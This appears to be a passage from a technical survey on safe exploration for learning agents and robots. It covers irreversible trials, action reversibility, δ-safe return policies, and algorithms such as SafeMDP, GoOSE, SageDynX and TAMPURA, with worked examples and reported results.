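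OHCAM already estimates the probability that each action works, so it could limit the chance of failure fairly easily, for example by trying only actions with at least a 90% chance of success. A trial at exactly 90% has an entropy of 0.47 bits, about half that of a trial at 50%, but fails only a fifth as often. The agent would need about twice as many trials to learn the same amount, with less than half as many failures. This assumes that the estimates are accurate and that such trials are available. OHCAM's experiments didn't include a limit of this kind.

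A limit on refused actions would still not cover everything that can go wrong. In the block-stacking task, the arm could place one block on another with a magnetic block in between, which put excessive torque on its joints. OHCAM's score measures how much the agent would learn from an outcome and does not account for the harm that outcome could do, so a person supervised all the robot experiments.

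## When a failed trial cannot be undone

NOAM and OLAM can run many trials because both assume that a failed action changes nothing and that the agent notices the failure at once. In Lamanna and colleagues' algorithm for OLAM, the agent observes the new state after a successful action, but after a failed one it keeps the previous state without observing again.

A physical arm can break this assumption in several ways:

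- The failed attempt changes the state. The fingers miss the cup and knock it over.
- The agent notices the failure late. The sensors report a firm grip, and the cup slips out two actions later. The learner records the grasp as a success and blames whichever action was under way when the cup fell.
- The trial succeeds but has an unwanted lasting effect. The drawer opens as intended, and an upright cup tips over and soaks the papers next to it.

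A failed trial can also make the learned rules wrong. Suppose the arm tries to grasp an upright cup, fails, and knocks it onto its side. OLAM's recorded state still has the cup upright. OLAM then tries to roll the cup to test whether rolling requires it to be on its side. The cup rolls, so OLAM infers that an upright cup can roll and removes a real precondition. Its supposedly safe model now permits an action that will fail. Observing the state after every attempt would prevent this error, but it would not undo a spill.

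### A successful trial that ruins the task

Even if every refused action is harmless, an agent can do damage with actions that work. For example, a robot may have to pack a cup and a spoon and then seal the box. It can put things in and take them out while the box is unsealed. Sealing works whatever is inside, and no action removes the seal. Three facts describe the state (the cup is packed, the spoon is packed, the box is sealed), so there are eight possible states. The robot can still reach the goal from all four unsealed states, and one sealed state is the goal. The other three sealed states are dead ends, from which no sequence of actions leads to the goal.

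Suppose the robot has seen the box sealed once, with both objects inside, so its safe model lists both as preconditions for sealing. To test whether the spoon matters, the one-at-a-time method makes the robot seal the box with only the cup inside. The trial succeeds and the safe model becomes more permissive, but the robot can no longer do its job, even though no action failed. Both OLAM and NOAM would count this trial as worth making, because their tests measure only what the agent would learn. The unnecessary precondition had protected the robot by accident, since it allowed sealing only in the one state where sealing did no harm.

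*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) shows the same problem with a moving robot. The robot explores a grid of squares with heights from 1 to 5. It can step down any cliff but can climb only one level at a time. If a climb is too steep, the robot stays where it is, so a failed climb does no harm. But a robot that always heads for unseen squares steps down into a pit and gets stuck before it has seen the whole map.

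### Which actions an agent can take back

Planning researchers call an action reversible if later actions can undo all its effects. *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming* (2021) calls an action uniformly reversible if the same sequence of actions undoes it in every state where the agent might have taken it. Packing the cup is uniformly reversible, because taking it out always restores the previous state. Sealing the box is irreversible. An action may be reversible from every state the agent can reach from its starting point, but not from every possible combination of facts.

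A yes-or-no test of reversibility does not measure how much it costs to undo an action. In *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026) ask whether an agent can reverse an action within a given budget when actions may have several outcomes. In their example of a shopping program, returning an item costs 10 and every other action costs 1. Adding an item to the cart either works or fails because the item has sold out. The program can restore the earlier situation with one action in both cases, so a budget of 1 is enough. To undo an order that has already shipped, the program must return the item, search again and add it to the cart again, which costs at least 12. Adding can fail any number of times, so the worst-case cost has no upper limit.

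Canonaco and colleagues tested 1,871 actions from standard planning problems with uncertain outcomes:

| Result | Actions |
|---|---|
| reversible at a bounded worst-case cost | 383 |
| return guaranteed eventually, but no cost limit found | 506 |
| return possible, but no guarantee found | 11 |
| certainly irreversible | 158 |
| undecided | 813 |

The 383 actions with a bounded cost take at most two steps to undo. But the tests leave 43% of the actions undecided even with the true action model, which an agent that is still learning doesn't have.

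### Requiring a way home

Moldovan and Abbeel deal with uncertain rules directly. Moldovan and Abbeel don't assume, as R-MAX does, that the agent can always get back, and instead require it to behave so that it can. They choose a home state and a safety level δ. A way of exploring is δ-safe if there is a return policy that would bring the agent home with probability at least δ if someone recalled it at a random moment:

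there is a π_r such that Pr(agent reaches home by following π_r from the state where the recall finds it) ≥ δ

The probability covers both chance events and the agent's uncertainty about the rules. Under this requirement, a robot helicopter can probably land whenever the experimenter ends the flight.

Safety requires a single return policy that is likely enough to work across the possible versions of the rules, not just some way back in each version. In one of Moldovan and Abbeel's examples, the agent knows that one of two routes leads back from a certain state, but not which one. Each version has a return policy that works, but no single policy is sure to work. They also show that a list of forbidden states can't replace this requirement, because the same action in the same state can belong to both a safe and an unsafe way of exploring. Deciding whether any δ-safe way of exploring exists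 is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. Their algorithm uses a stricter condition that it can check quickly, so it may reject some safe ways of exploring.

They tested the algorithm on a map of a two-by-one-kilometre area of Mars. The simulated rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of no more than 5. The table shows how much each explorer reduced its uncertainty about the terrain in 15,000 steps, measured as a drop in entropy.

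| Safety level δ | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| none | 3,214 |

The explorer without a safety requirement soon got stuck in a crater, so the safe explorer learned more than twice as much even at the strictest setting in the table. At a safety level of 1.0, exploration was impossible. The safe explorer learned the most at 0.70, but few operators would accept up to a 30% chance of losing a real rover. A return requirement alone isn't enough. In a similar simulation in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016), neither a rover that only avoided unsafe terrain nor one that only planned for its return explored well.

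### Certifying the return with the safe model

An agent that learns action rules can use its safe model to check whether it can get back from a trial, because every plan from that model works. Before the trial, it can use the planner to look for a safe plan home from each state the trial might leave it in. If there is one for every state, the agent is certain to get back. The trial can't invalidate these plans, since new evidence only makes the safe model more permissive. The plans also avoid the problem of the two routes, because each one works under every rule that still fits the evidence.

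The agent may not know all of the action's effects, but one success limits the possible outcomes of later trials. As shown earlier, any effect still in doubt is also a candidate precondition. If the candidate already holds, the effect would change nothing, so only candidates that are false in the trial can change unexpectedly. A trial with j false candidates therefore has at most 2^j successful outcomes, plus the refusal. The agent needs at most three return plans if it tests one candidate at a time, and up to 1,025 if it tests ten together. Before the first success, the action might change any fact, so the agent would need a return plan from almost every state.

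The certificate can be too strict. Suppose an arm has grasped the cup and put it down only in the light, and has switched the lamp off and on only with an empty gripper. It could now try grasping the cup in the dark. If the grasp is refused, no harm is done, since the arm can switch the lamp back on. If the grasp works, the arm will be holding the cup in the dark, and its safe model permits neither putting a cup down in the dark nor using the switch with a full gripper. Both actions might well work, but the arm can find out only by trying them in that state, which it never enters if it requires a certified return.

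If Aineto and Scala's complete model contains no way back from an outcome, none exists. The agent can then accept trials from which the safe model guarantees a return and reject those whose success would certainly strand it. It has to use judgement for the rest.

Home also needs a sensible definition, because a truck that burns fuel or a cook that cracks an egg never returns to exactly the same state. It is usually enough that the agent can still solve the problems it expects to face. The planner must then check each possible outcome against each kind of problem, which adds time to planning that can already be slow with a safe model. Under any definition, the certificate covers only facts that the agent can represent and refused actions that leave the state unchanged.

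### When a trial is worth its risk

If the agent can't certify a return, it has to weigh the possible gain against the possible loss. Let p be the chance that the trial succeeds, N the number of problems the agent will face in future, and q the share of them that it can solve only if the trial succeeds. Let v be the value of solving one problem and C the cost of a failure. The trial is worth making if

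p × N × q × v > (1 − p) × C

The table shows how many future problems are needed to justify the trial if q is 5% and the loss is measured in solved problems, so that v = 1.

| Cost of a failure | 70% chance of success | 95% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 solved problem | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 86 | 11 | 3 |
| 100 | 858 | 106 | 21 |
| 1,000 | 8,572 | 1,053 | 203 |

A robot that will pack boxes for years can justify trials that would be too risky for one that will work for a single afternoon. The rule is slightly too strict, because it ignores what the robot can learn from a failure. It also needs an estimate of p, which OHCAM produces, while NOAM and OLAM record only whether an outcome is settled. When the cost of failure is high, a small error in p can reverse the decision. At a cost of 100 and with 50 future problems, the trial is worth making if p is 99% but not if it is 95%.

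The number of future problems stops mattering if a failure ends the agent's career. The cost then includes every problem it would otherwise have solved, so it grows with N just as the benefit does. If the agent can already solve a share r of its problems, and the lost work is the only cost, N cancels out and the condition becomes

p > r ÷ (r + q)

If an agent solves half its problems and a successful trial would let it solve another 5% of all its problems, the trial is worth the risk only if its chance of success is above 91%, however long the agent expects to work. If the agent solves only 5% now, a chance above 50% is enough. An agent that can't do anything useful yet has little to lose except its hardware.

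This rule can also accept a lot of risk over time. Suppose the agent at 50% has ten such trials, each with a 95% chance of success and each adding 5% if it works. The rule says the first nine are worth making and the tenth breaks even. If the agent makes all ten, it has a 60% chance of ending up able to solve every problem and a 40% chance of being destroyed. Its expected share of solved problems rises only from 50% to 60%. Someone with a thousand cheap robots might accept that, but someone with a single expensive one probably wouldn't.

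If the harm from a failure has no upper limit, then under the rule the agent must refuse every trial unless p is exactly 1. Under the conditions set out earlier, steps that are certain to work teach it nothing, so it stops learning. It can keep experimenting only where it can limit the damage, for instance by certifying that it can return from every outcome.

### Learning when to do nothing

Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that can make arbitrarily bad mistakes and cannot ask for help. In each round the agent sees a situation and either abstains, which always earns 0, or commits to a policy it already has. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The agent observes the reward only if it commits, so it learns nothing by abstaining, just as an agent learns nothing by following safe plans.

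The model also assumes that the policy is known to be worthwhile in one familiar situation, that the reward changes by at most L per unit of distance between situations, and that situations are drawn independently from the same distribution. The agent's regret is the total reward it loses compared with always making the better choice. Learning succeeds if the average regret per round approaches zero.

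Liaw and Plaut prove two negative results:

1. Caution is necessary. If very unfamiliar situations are common enough that the average distance from the familiar one is infinite, there are rewards for which any agent that always commits in the first round has infinite expected regret. This rules out the usual practice of trying every option once at the start.
2. Caution isn't always enough. Suppose there are T rounds and every situation lies at distance T. Committing might always earn 1, or it might always earn 1 − LT, and the agent can't tell which without trying. If L is 1 and T is 1,000, a single commitment may lose 999, while never committing may lose 1,000. No algorithm can guarantee that the average regret disappears.

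In the second result, the possible loss grows with the possible gain, so a longer future doesn't help justify the risk. The same is true when a failure permanently stops the agent from acting.

Their algorithm avoids the worst losses by committing only within a certain distance of the familiar situation. It divides this region into small cubes, commits in each cube until the evidence shows that doing so is harmful, and always abstains outside the region. The region's radius is the natural logarithm of the number of rounds, T, which is about 14 for a million rounds. For any fixed source of situations, the average regret approaches zero, but this can be slow. If ten numbers describe each situation, the main term in the bound on total regret grows roughly as T^(11/12), which is nearly linear.

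These results carry over to action models only in part. Doing nothing is safe for a robot arm at rest but not for a helicopter in the air. Similar situations can have different outcomes, since a single fact, such as whether the gripper is full, can decide whether an action works. The results also assume that there are no dead ends. A bad commitment causes a large loss, but the next round starts afresh, and any particular loss becomes bearable if T is large enough. Liaw and Plaut name traps that the agent can't escape as a topic for future work.

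An agent needs some outside information to reliably avoid mistakes it cannot undo. If one of two actions is wonderful, the other is disastrous, and nothing distinguishes them, the agent can only guess.

### Demonstrations, simulators and supervisors

A demonstration lets the agent observe a success without taking the risk itself. For the arm that might get stuck in the dark, one recording of someone putting a cup down without light would make the return plan safe, and the arm could then test the grasp. But recordings cover only what the demonstrator chose to do, so they show that a step can be undone only if the demonstrator undoes it. A hundred recordings of someone packing and sealing boxes would not show the agent that sealing is final. If the demonstrator steers a different arm with a stronger grip, the recorded successes may not carry over to the agent's arm.

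In a simulator, the agent can fail any number of times. Lamanna and colleagues ran OLAM's trials this way, using a program that already contained the true rules of each domain. This is reasonable for testing the algorithm, but someone who has such a program doesn't need to learn the rules. A physics simulator is more useful because it can predict that a cup will slip without a list of preconditions, though it may get friction or weight wrong. Learning from a simulated grasp that wrongly succeeds would make the safe model unsafe, as a faulty sensor can. It would therefore be sensible to use simulated trials only to estimate p and look for dead ends, and to update the safe model only from real successes.

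A supervisor can stop a trial before it starts. Canonaco and colleagues suggest asking for human approval whenever an agent has no acceptable limit on the cost of undoing an action. Their shopping program could add items to the cart by itself but might need permission to place an order. Some of the research that Liaw and Plaut review includes proofs of guarantees for agents that ask a mentor a limited number of questions. The limit is important because approvals take time. NOAM's exploration phase allows up to 50,000 failed attempts, and a person who spent five seconds approving each one would need about 69 hours, so the agent would have to save its questions for trials without a certified return.

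A supervisor's judgement can also be wrong, especially about a machine that fails in ways people don't. And a veto gives the agent no information about whether the action would have worked. If the supervisor forbids grasping in the dark, the arm will have to request approval again the next time a task requires it.

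## Exploration of physical systems from within a region known to be safe

An agent that follows only safe symbolic plans learns nothing about its actions, but trying anything else risks a failure. Methods developed for robots and other physical systems can avoid this problem if safety changes gradually from one state to the next. The agent keeps a pessimistic set of states that it has certified as safe and an optimistic set of states that may turn out to be safe. It acts only in the pessimistic set and uses the optimistic set to choose where to take measurements.

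### Certifying how far an arm can reach

Suppose a robot arm holds a box close to its body, and its operator wants to know how far it can extend before the weight overloads the shoulder motor. The safety score is the motor's spare torque in newton-metres, which must not fall below zero. With the box drawn in, the measured score is 30. The operator knows that the box weighs at most 10 kg, so each centimetre of extension lowers the score by at most about 1. From this one measurement, the operator can conclude that the score will be at least 10 after 20 cm of extension and at least 0 after 30 cm, so every extension up to 30 cm is safe.

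The box really weighs about 5 kg, so the score falls by only 0.5 per centimetre and reaches zero at 60 cm. Without this information, the arm can still safely extend to 30 cm and measure again. The score there is 15, which can't drop below zero within the next 15 cm, so the certified region now extends to 45 cm.

| Measurement | Reach (cm) | Score | Certified up to (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
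| 2 | 30 | 15 | 45 |
| 3 | 45 | 7.5 | 52.5 |
| 4 | 52.5 | 3.75 | 56.3 |
| 5 | 56.3 | 1.88 | 58.1 |
| 6 | 58.1 | 0.94 | 59.1 |
| 7 | 59.1 | 0.47 | 59.5 |

Each measurement halves the remaining distance to the true limit, and the arm never passes it. If the operator accepts an uncertainty of 1 in the score, the arm can stop after the seventh measurement, because the score at the edge of the certified region must then lie between 0 and 0.94.

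The speed of this process depends on the assumed rate limit. If the operator knew only that the box weighed at most 20 kg, the arm would have to assume that the score could fall by 2 per centimetre, and it would need seven measurements instead of three to certify a reach of 50 cm. Measurement errors also slow the process, because the arm has to rely on the lowest score consistent with the reading. If the reading at 30 cm shows only that the score is between 13 and 17, the arm can certify 43 cm instead of 45. It can repeat the measurement to narrow the range.

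### SafeMDP: certify, check the way back, then measure

SafeMDP, the algorithm in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, applies this idea to an agent that moves between a finite number of states. The agent knows where each action leads but not how safe each state is, and it must start with a few states known to be safe.

To estimate the scores, SafeMDP uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that assumes similar states have similar scores. It gives a prediction for every state along with a measure of its uncertainty. From these, SafeMDP computes a lower bound l(s) and an upper bound u(s) on the score of each state s. It keeps the tightest bounds found so far, so new data never shrink the certified set. One cycle has five steps:

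1. Certify a state s if some state s′ that is already in the safe set satisfies l(s′) − L × d(s, s′) ≥ h. Here L is the rate limit, d is the distance between the two states and h is the lowest acceptable score.
2. Keep only the states that the agent can reach in one step from the previous safe set, and from which it can return to that set through certified states.
3. Among the remaining states, find those where a measurement as high as u(s) would certify at least one new state.
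4. Pick the one with the widest gap between its bounds, go there by the shortest certified path and measure the score.
5. Update the bounds and start again, unless no useful state has a gap wider than a chosen tolerance.

For the arm, L is 1 and h is 0. The second step is a version of Moldovan and Abbeel's return requirement. Only the third step uses optimism, which helps to choose among states that are already safe.

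If the assumptions hold, the agent avoids every unsafe state with probability at least 1 − δ, where the user chooses δ. After a finite number of measurements, it also finds all the states that any method could certify from the same starting point, up to the tolerance.

In the Mars simulation from the previous section, the rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, but SafeMDP used a limit of 25 degrees to leave a margin. It explored more than 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 measurements. A version that measured the most uncertain safe move, without checking whether the result could certify anything new as safe, was also safe but covered only a small part of the area.

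The experiment used much narrower confidence intervals than the theorem requires, so it didn't have the full guarantee. With ten measurements, a δ of 5% and even a modest value of 1 for the theorem's measure of how much those measurements could reveal, each interval would extend about 211 standard deviations to either side of the prediction. The experiment used about 1.4, which was meant to make each step safe with a certain probability, but not the whole run.

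### Accepting, investigating or rejecting a target

SafeMDP maps the whole safe region, even if the task needs only part of it. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* describes a successor that avoids this, called GoOSE (Goal-Oriented Safe Exploration). Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2019), in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*, let any existing method propose a target, including one that ignores safety, and put a check between the proposal and the action:

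- Accept the target if it is in the pessimistic set.
- Investigate it if it is only in the optimistic set, by measuring safe states that could help to certify it.
- Reject it once it drops out of the optimistic set, and ask for another proposal.

The optimistic set contains the states that the agent could still certify if the scores were as good as their upper bounds allow. If the operator asks the arm to reach 20 cm, GoOSE accepts the target after the first measurement. A target of 50 cm needs two more measurements. GoOSE takes all seven measurements in the table before rejecting a target of 80 cm, whereas SafeMDP would take all seven for any of these targets.

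A rejected target isn't necessarily dangerous. A rover may reject a flat plateau because a ravine lies in the way and no measurement from the near side can certify that the far side is safe.

When GoOSE investigates, it starts with the uncertain states that seem most relevant to the target, such as those on the best path to it through the optimistic set. The safety guarantee holds however these states are ranked, so a poor ranking only slows exploration. GoOSE also applies the certification rule repeatedly before it measures again, so it can certify a whole chain of states at once if each state certifies the next, while SafeMDP advances one state per cycle.

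Turchetta and colleagues compared GoOSE with SafeMDP on 64 route-finding problems at 16 sites on Mars. GoOSE needed 30% as many measurements as SafeMDP to find its first safe path, and its exploration cost was about 13% as high. A third method, SEO, needed 38% as many measurements as SafeMDP and had under 1% of its exploration cost, but it took about 14 times as much computing time per step as GoOSE and isn't guaranteed to find a path when one exists. In 800 artificial landscapes, GoOSE needed about 40% as many measurements as SafeMDP.

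*Transductive Active Learning* (2024) describes the expansion in SafeOpt, the optimization method that SafeMDP extends, as "undirected", and presents GoOSE as a response. The difference between SafeOpt and GoOSE resembles the one between OLAM and NOAM. But NOAM executes an optimistic plan to see whether it works, while GoOSE first gathers evidence from safe states and goes to the target only after certifying that it is safe.

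### Why safe measurements can be informative

When the arm extends to 30 cm for the first time, its score there could be anything from 0 to 60. Every score in that range is safe, so the arm can go there without knowing which one it will get. It then learns about the states further out from the score it observes.

An agent that follows a safe symbolic plan sees only that each action worked, as expected, and not how close the action came to failing.

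The arm also needs a link between neighbouring states, which the rate limit provides. Yes-or-no preconditions have no such link. Suppose an action scores 1 in a state where it works and 0 where it doesn't, and we require a score of 1. A single fact, such as whether the gripper is empty, can change the score from 1 to 0, so the rate limit is 1 per fact. A success then guarantees a score of only 1 − 1 = 0 in a state that differs by one fact, so SafeMDP's rule certifies no state beyond the one where the action already worked.

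A symbolic learner can learn more from a single trial than one that relies on smoothness. For example, one successful grasp in the dark shows that grasping does not require the lamp to be on in any state. But the agent has to go outside the safe model to run that trial, whereas a learner that relies on smoothness can make its smaller gains within the safe region.

### When the smoothness assumption is wrong

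The certificate is valid only if the score never falls faster than the assumed rate limit. If the box actually weighs 20 kg, the score falls by 2 per centimetre and the arm can safely extend only 15 cm. After the first measurement, the method would still certify 30 cm, where the true score is −30. The motor would fail on the arm's first move, before any observation had contradicted the assumed limit.

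The arm could reduce this danger by measuring on the way. At 10 cm, the score should be at least 20 but would be 10, so the arm could stop while it was still safe. SafeMDP and GoOSE, as published, don't include such a check, and it would not help with a sudden change. If the box catches on a shelf at 12 cm, the load may jump within a millimetre, and measurements at 11 cm would not reveal the danger.

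The rate limit is rarely known in practice, and Turchetta and colleagues point out that it is hard to estimate for an unknown function. In their experiments they therefore certified states directly from the Gaussian process's confidence intervals, as the SafeMDP experiment had done. This replaces the explicit limit with the model's settings, mainly how quickly scores may vary with distance. For the 2016 rover, these settings had to be tuned to make exploration both safe and useful. In 2019, Turchetta and colleagues fitted them to each site using 1,000 noisy measurements taken at random locations, and they suggest that such measurements could come from satellite images. A robot without this data would have to rely on guessed settings, which are dangerous if they assume the terrain is smoother than it is.

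### Learning how a system moves while keeping it safe

SafeMDP and GoOSE assume that the agent knows where its actions lead. A drone in gusty air may know exactly which areas to avoid but not how it will respond to its own propellers. It can't predict precisely where it will end up, so it can't go to a chosen state to take a measurement. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) addresses this case.

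The agent keeps a set of possible models of its own motion, all consistent with the data. A plan is pessimistically safe if, under all of these models, it obeys the constraints and ends in a region where the agent can remain safe indefinitely. Among such plans, the agent chooses one that would pass through a poorly understood situation under at least one model.

The agent learns something whether or not the real path reaches the informative situation it planned for. If the path stays close to the predicted one, the agent reaches that situation or passes near it. If the path deviates by more than small model errors could explain, the agent must have passed through another situation that its model described poorly, and it has now recorded what happened there.

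A safe plan can be informative here because the consistent models all predict that the drone will stay within bounds but give different predictions of exactly where it will go.

Prajapat and colleagues use this rule in SageDynX, an algorithm for an agent that also has a task. The algorithm computes the best result possible under the most favourable model and a guaranteed lower bound on what the agent can achieve with a safe plan. Once the two are close enough, it stops exploring, even if much of the system is still uncertain. Aineto and Scala similarly suggest judging a safe plan against the complete model's shortest plan.

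With probability at least 1 − δ, SageDynX provably never violates a constraint and finds a nearly optimal plan after a finite number of updates, without resetting the system. Like GoOSE, it can't discover safe behaviour that is reachable only through unsafe behaviour. The optimality result covers a fixed number of steps ahead and requires a starting region where the agent already has a good model of its own motion.

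The error bound behind the guarantee can rise steeply with the planning horizon. If a small difference between two states can grow by 10% per step, an error of 0.01 per step can add up to about 1.8 over 31 steps, the horizon in the experiments. If it can grow by 50% per step, the bound exceeds 5,700, which is too large to be useful. Prajapat and colleagues acknowledge this exponential growth with the horizon in their analysis when differences can grow.

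SageDynX was tested on a simulated drone, racing car and pendulum. The drone had to follow a heart-shaped path and the car an oval track, and both started with little data about their own motion. SageDynX was compared with two simpler methods, one that never learned and one that explored before pursuing the task. Over ten runs, its total deviation from an agent that knew the true dynamics was about a tenth of theirs. Neither the drone nor the car violated a constraint. Computing one control sequence for the car took about 32 milliseconds, less than its 60-millisecond time step.

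The results are encouraging, but the experiments departed from the theory. The program checked 15 sampled models for the drone and the car instead of every consistent model. Earlier work by the group had shown that samples can be enough if the constraints are made slightly stricter, but Prajapat and colleagues left out this margin. The absence of violations therefore shows that the approximation worked on these systems, but gives little information about rare failures.

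### Optimistic plans in simulation, careful plans on the robot

TAMPURA, a planner for robot arms, comes closer to symbolic planning. Curtis, Matheos and colleagues (2024), in *Partially Observable Task and Motion Planning with Uncertainty and Risk Awareness*, use action rules with preconditions and effects, but some effects are only possible. In their example, picking up an object may leave the robot holding it or may break it, and the chances may depend on whether the object is glass. People write these rules, and the program learns the probabilities in a simulator:

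1. A planner finds optimistic plans, in which it may choose the outcome of each action.
2. The program simulates steps from these plans, starting with those whose outcomes it is least sure about, and counts what happens.
3. It makes unlikely outcomes more expensive, so that the planner stops relying on them, and repeats the process.
4. A second planner uses the estimated probabilities to find a plan that takes all the outcomes into account, and the robot carries out its first action.

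The penalty in the third step is the negative logarithm of an optimistic estimate of the outcome's probability. In the tenth round, the estimate is 0.9 for an untested outcome, 0.21 if nine simulations have failed to produce it, and 0.02 after 99 failures. The planner therefore tries promising but unproven ideas first, then drops the ones that don't work. These trials use only computing time, since the arm isn't involved.

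Curtis and colleagues also tested having the robot itself follow optimistic plans. The table gives the average score over 20 runs, where 1 is the maximum and slower solutions score lower. All three versions had the same written rules. The optimistic version used the learned probabilities to choose a plan but assumed that each action would have the planned outcome. The version without learning treated all possible outcomes as equally likely.

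| Simulated task | Risk-aware plans | Optimistic plans | No learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put objects of an uncertain type in a bowl | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.00 |
| Stack objects in uncertain positions | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| Find a hidden object | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| Slide a puck with unknown friction | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| Fetch blocks with an uncertain own position | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.00 |

Risk-aware planning made no clear difference in stacking, where the robot can recover from most failures. It helped much more in tasks with irreversible outcomes or many possible observations. This agrees with the case for caution in the previous section, although the scores combine success with speed and don't count accidents separately.

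Curtis and colleagues tried two tasks on a real arm and described the results qualitatively. In one, the arm searched for a small cube hidden among other objects. In the other, it moved cubes into a bowl while a person's hand moved around the table. The planner estimated the chance that the hand occupied each part of the workspace, let that estimate fade with time since the last sighting, and picked up the cubes in the order with the lowest risk of collision. It sometimes waited for the person to move away. Failures came mainly from inaccurate camera positions and from tension in the camera's cable, which the simulator didn't include.

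TAMPURA has no certified region, so it can choose a risky action if the expected reward is high enough. Its probabilities are also only as good as the simulator and the written list of possible effects.

### What symbolic planners could borrow

None of these groups tested their methods on learned safe and optimistic models like those OLAM and NOAM use, so the following ideas are conjecture.

The most direct approach is to measure margins on numeric preconditions. In the earlier NOAM example, a truck needs at least 3 units of fuel and has driven successfully with between 6 and 8. If the agent sees only successes and failures, it can't safely permit driving with less than 6. Suppose a sensor also shows how far the fuel pressure is above the level at which the engine stalls, and this margin can't fall by more than 1 bar per unit of fuel. If the margin is 1.5 bar at 6 units, the truck can safely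 drive with 4.5. If the margin is 0.75 bar at 4.5 units, the limit moves to 3.75, so the safe model expands without any failures.

This wouldn't contradict Mordoch and colleagues' proof that the convex hull is the best safe precondition, because they assume the agent observes only whether the action worked. But someone would have to supply the sensor and the rate limit. An action with several numeric preconditions would also need a separate margin for each, or the agent wouldn't know which limit it was approaching.

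Graded signals could make failures more useful too. NOAM records every refused grasp the same way, whether the cup was slightly or far too heavy. If the arm recorded how much the cup slipped, it could estimate how far it was from success. It might also lift a cup by a few millimetres first and use the result to decide whether to attempt the full lift. This works only if the small lift is itself safe.

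A simulator can estimate a trial's chance of success, as the previous section suggested. If it also tracked separate outcomes, as TAMPURA does, the agent could distinguish a harmless refusal from a broken cup.

NOAM could also adopt GoOSE's intermediate step. When its optimistic model proposes a plan with an uncertain action, the agent could first look for safe measurements that provide information about that action. It would then execute the plan only if the measurements show that the action is safe or if the remaining risk is acceptable.

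If a lamp is dimmed step by step while a robot arm checks how clearly its camera sees a cup, a yes-or-no condition about the light might become a numeric one with a margin. Other conditions would be hard to learn gradually. If a machine starts only when a particular switch is on, the agent can't move the switch a little and see whether the machine nearly starts, so it still needs a trial, a demonstration or someone who already knows the rule.
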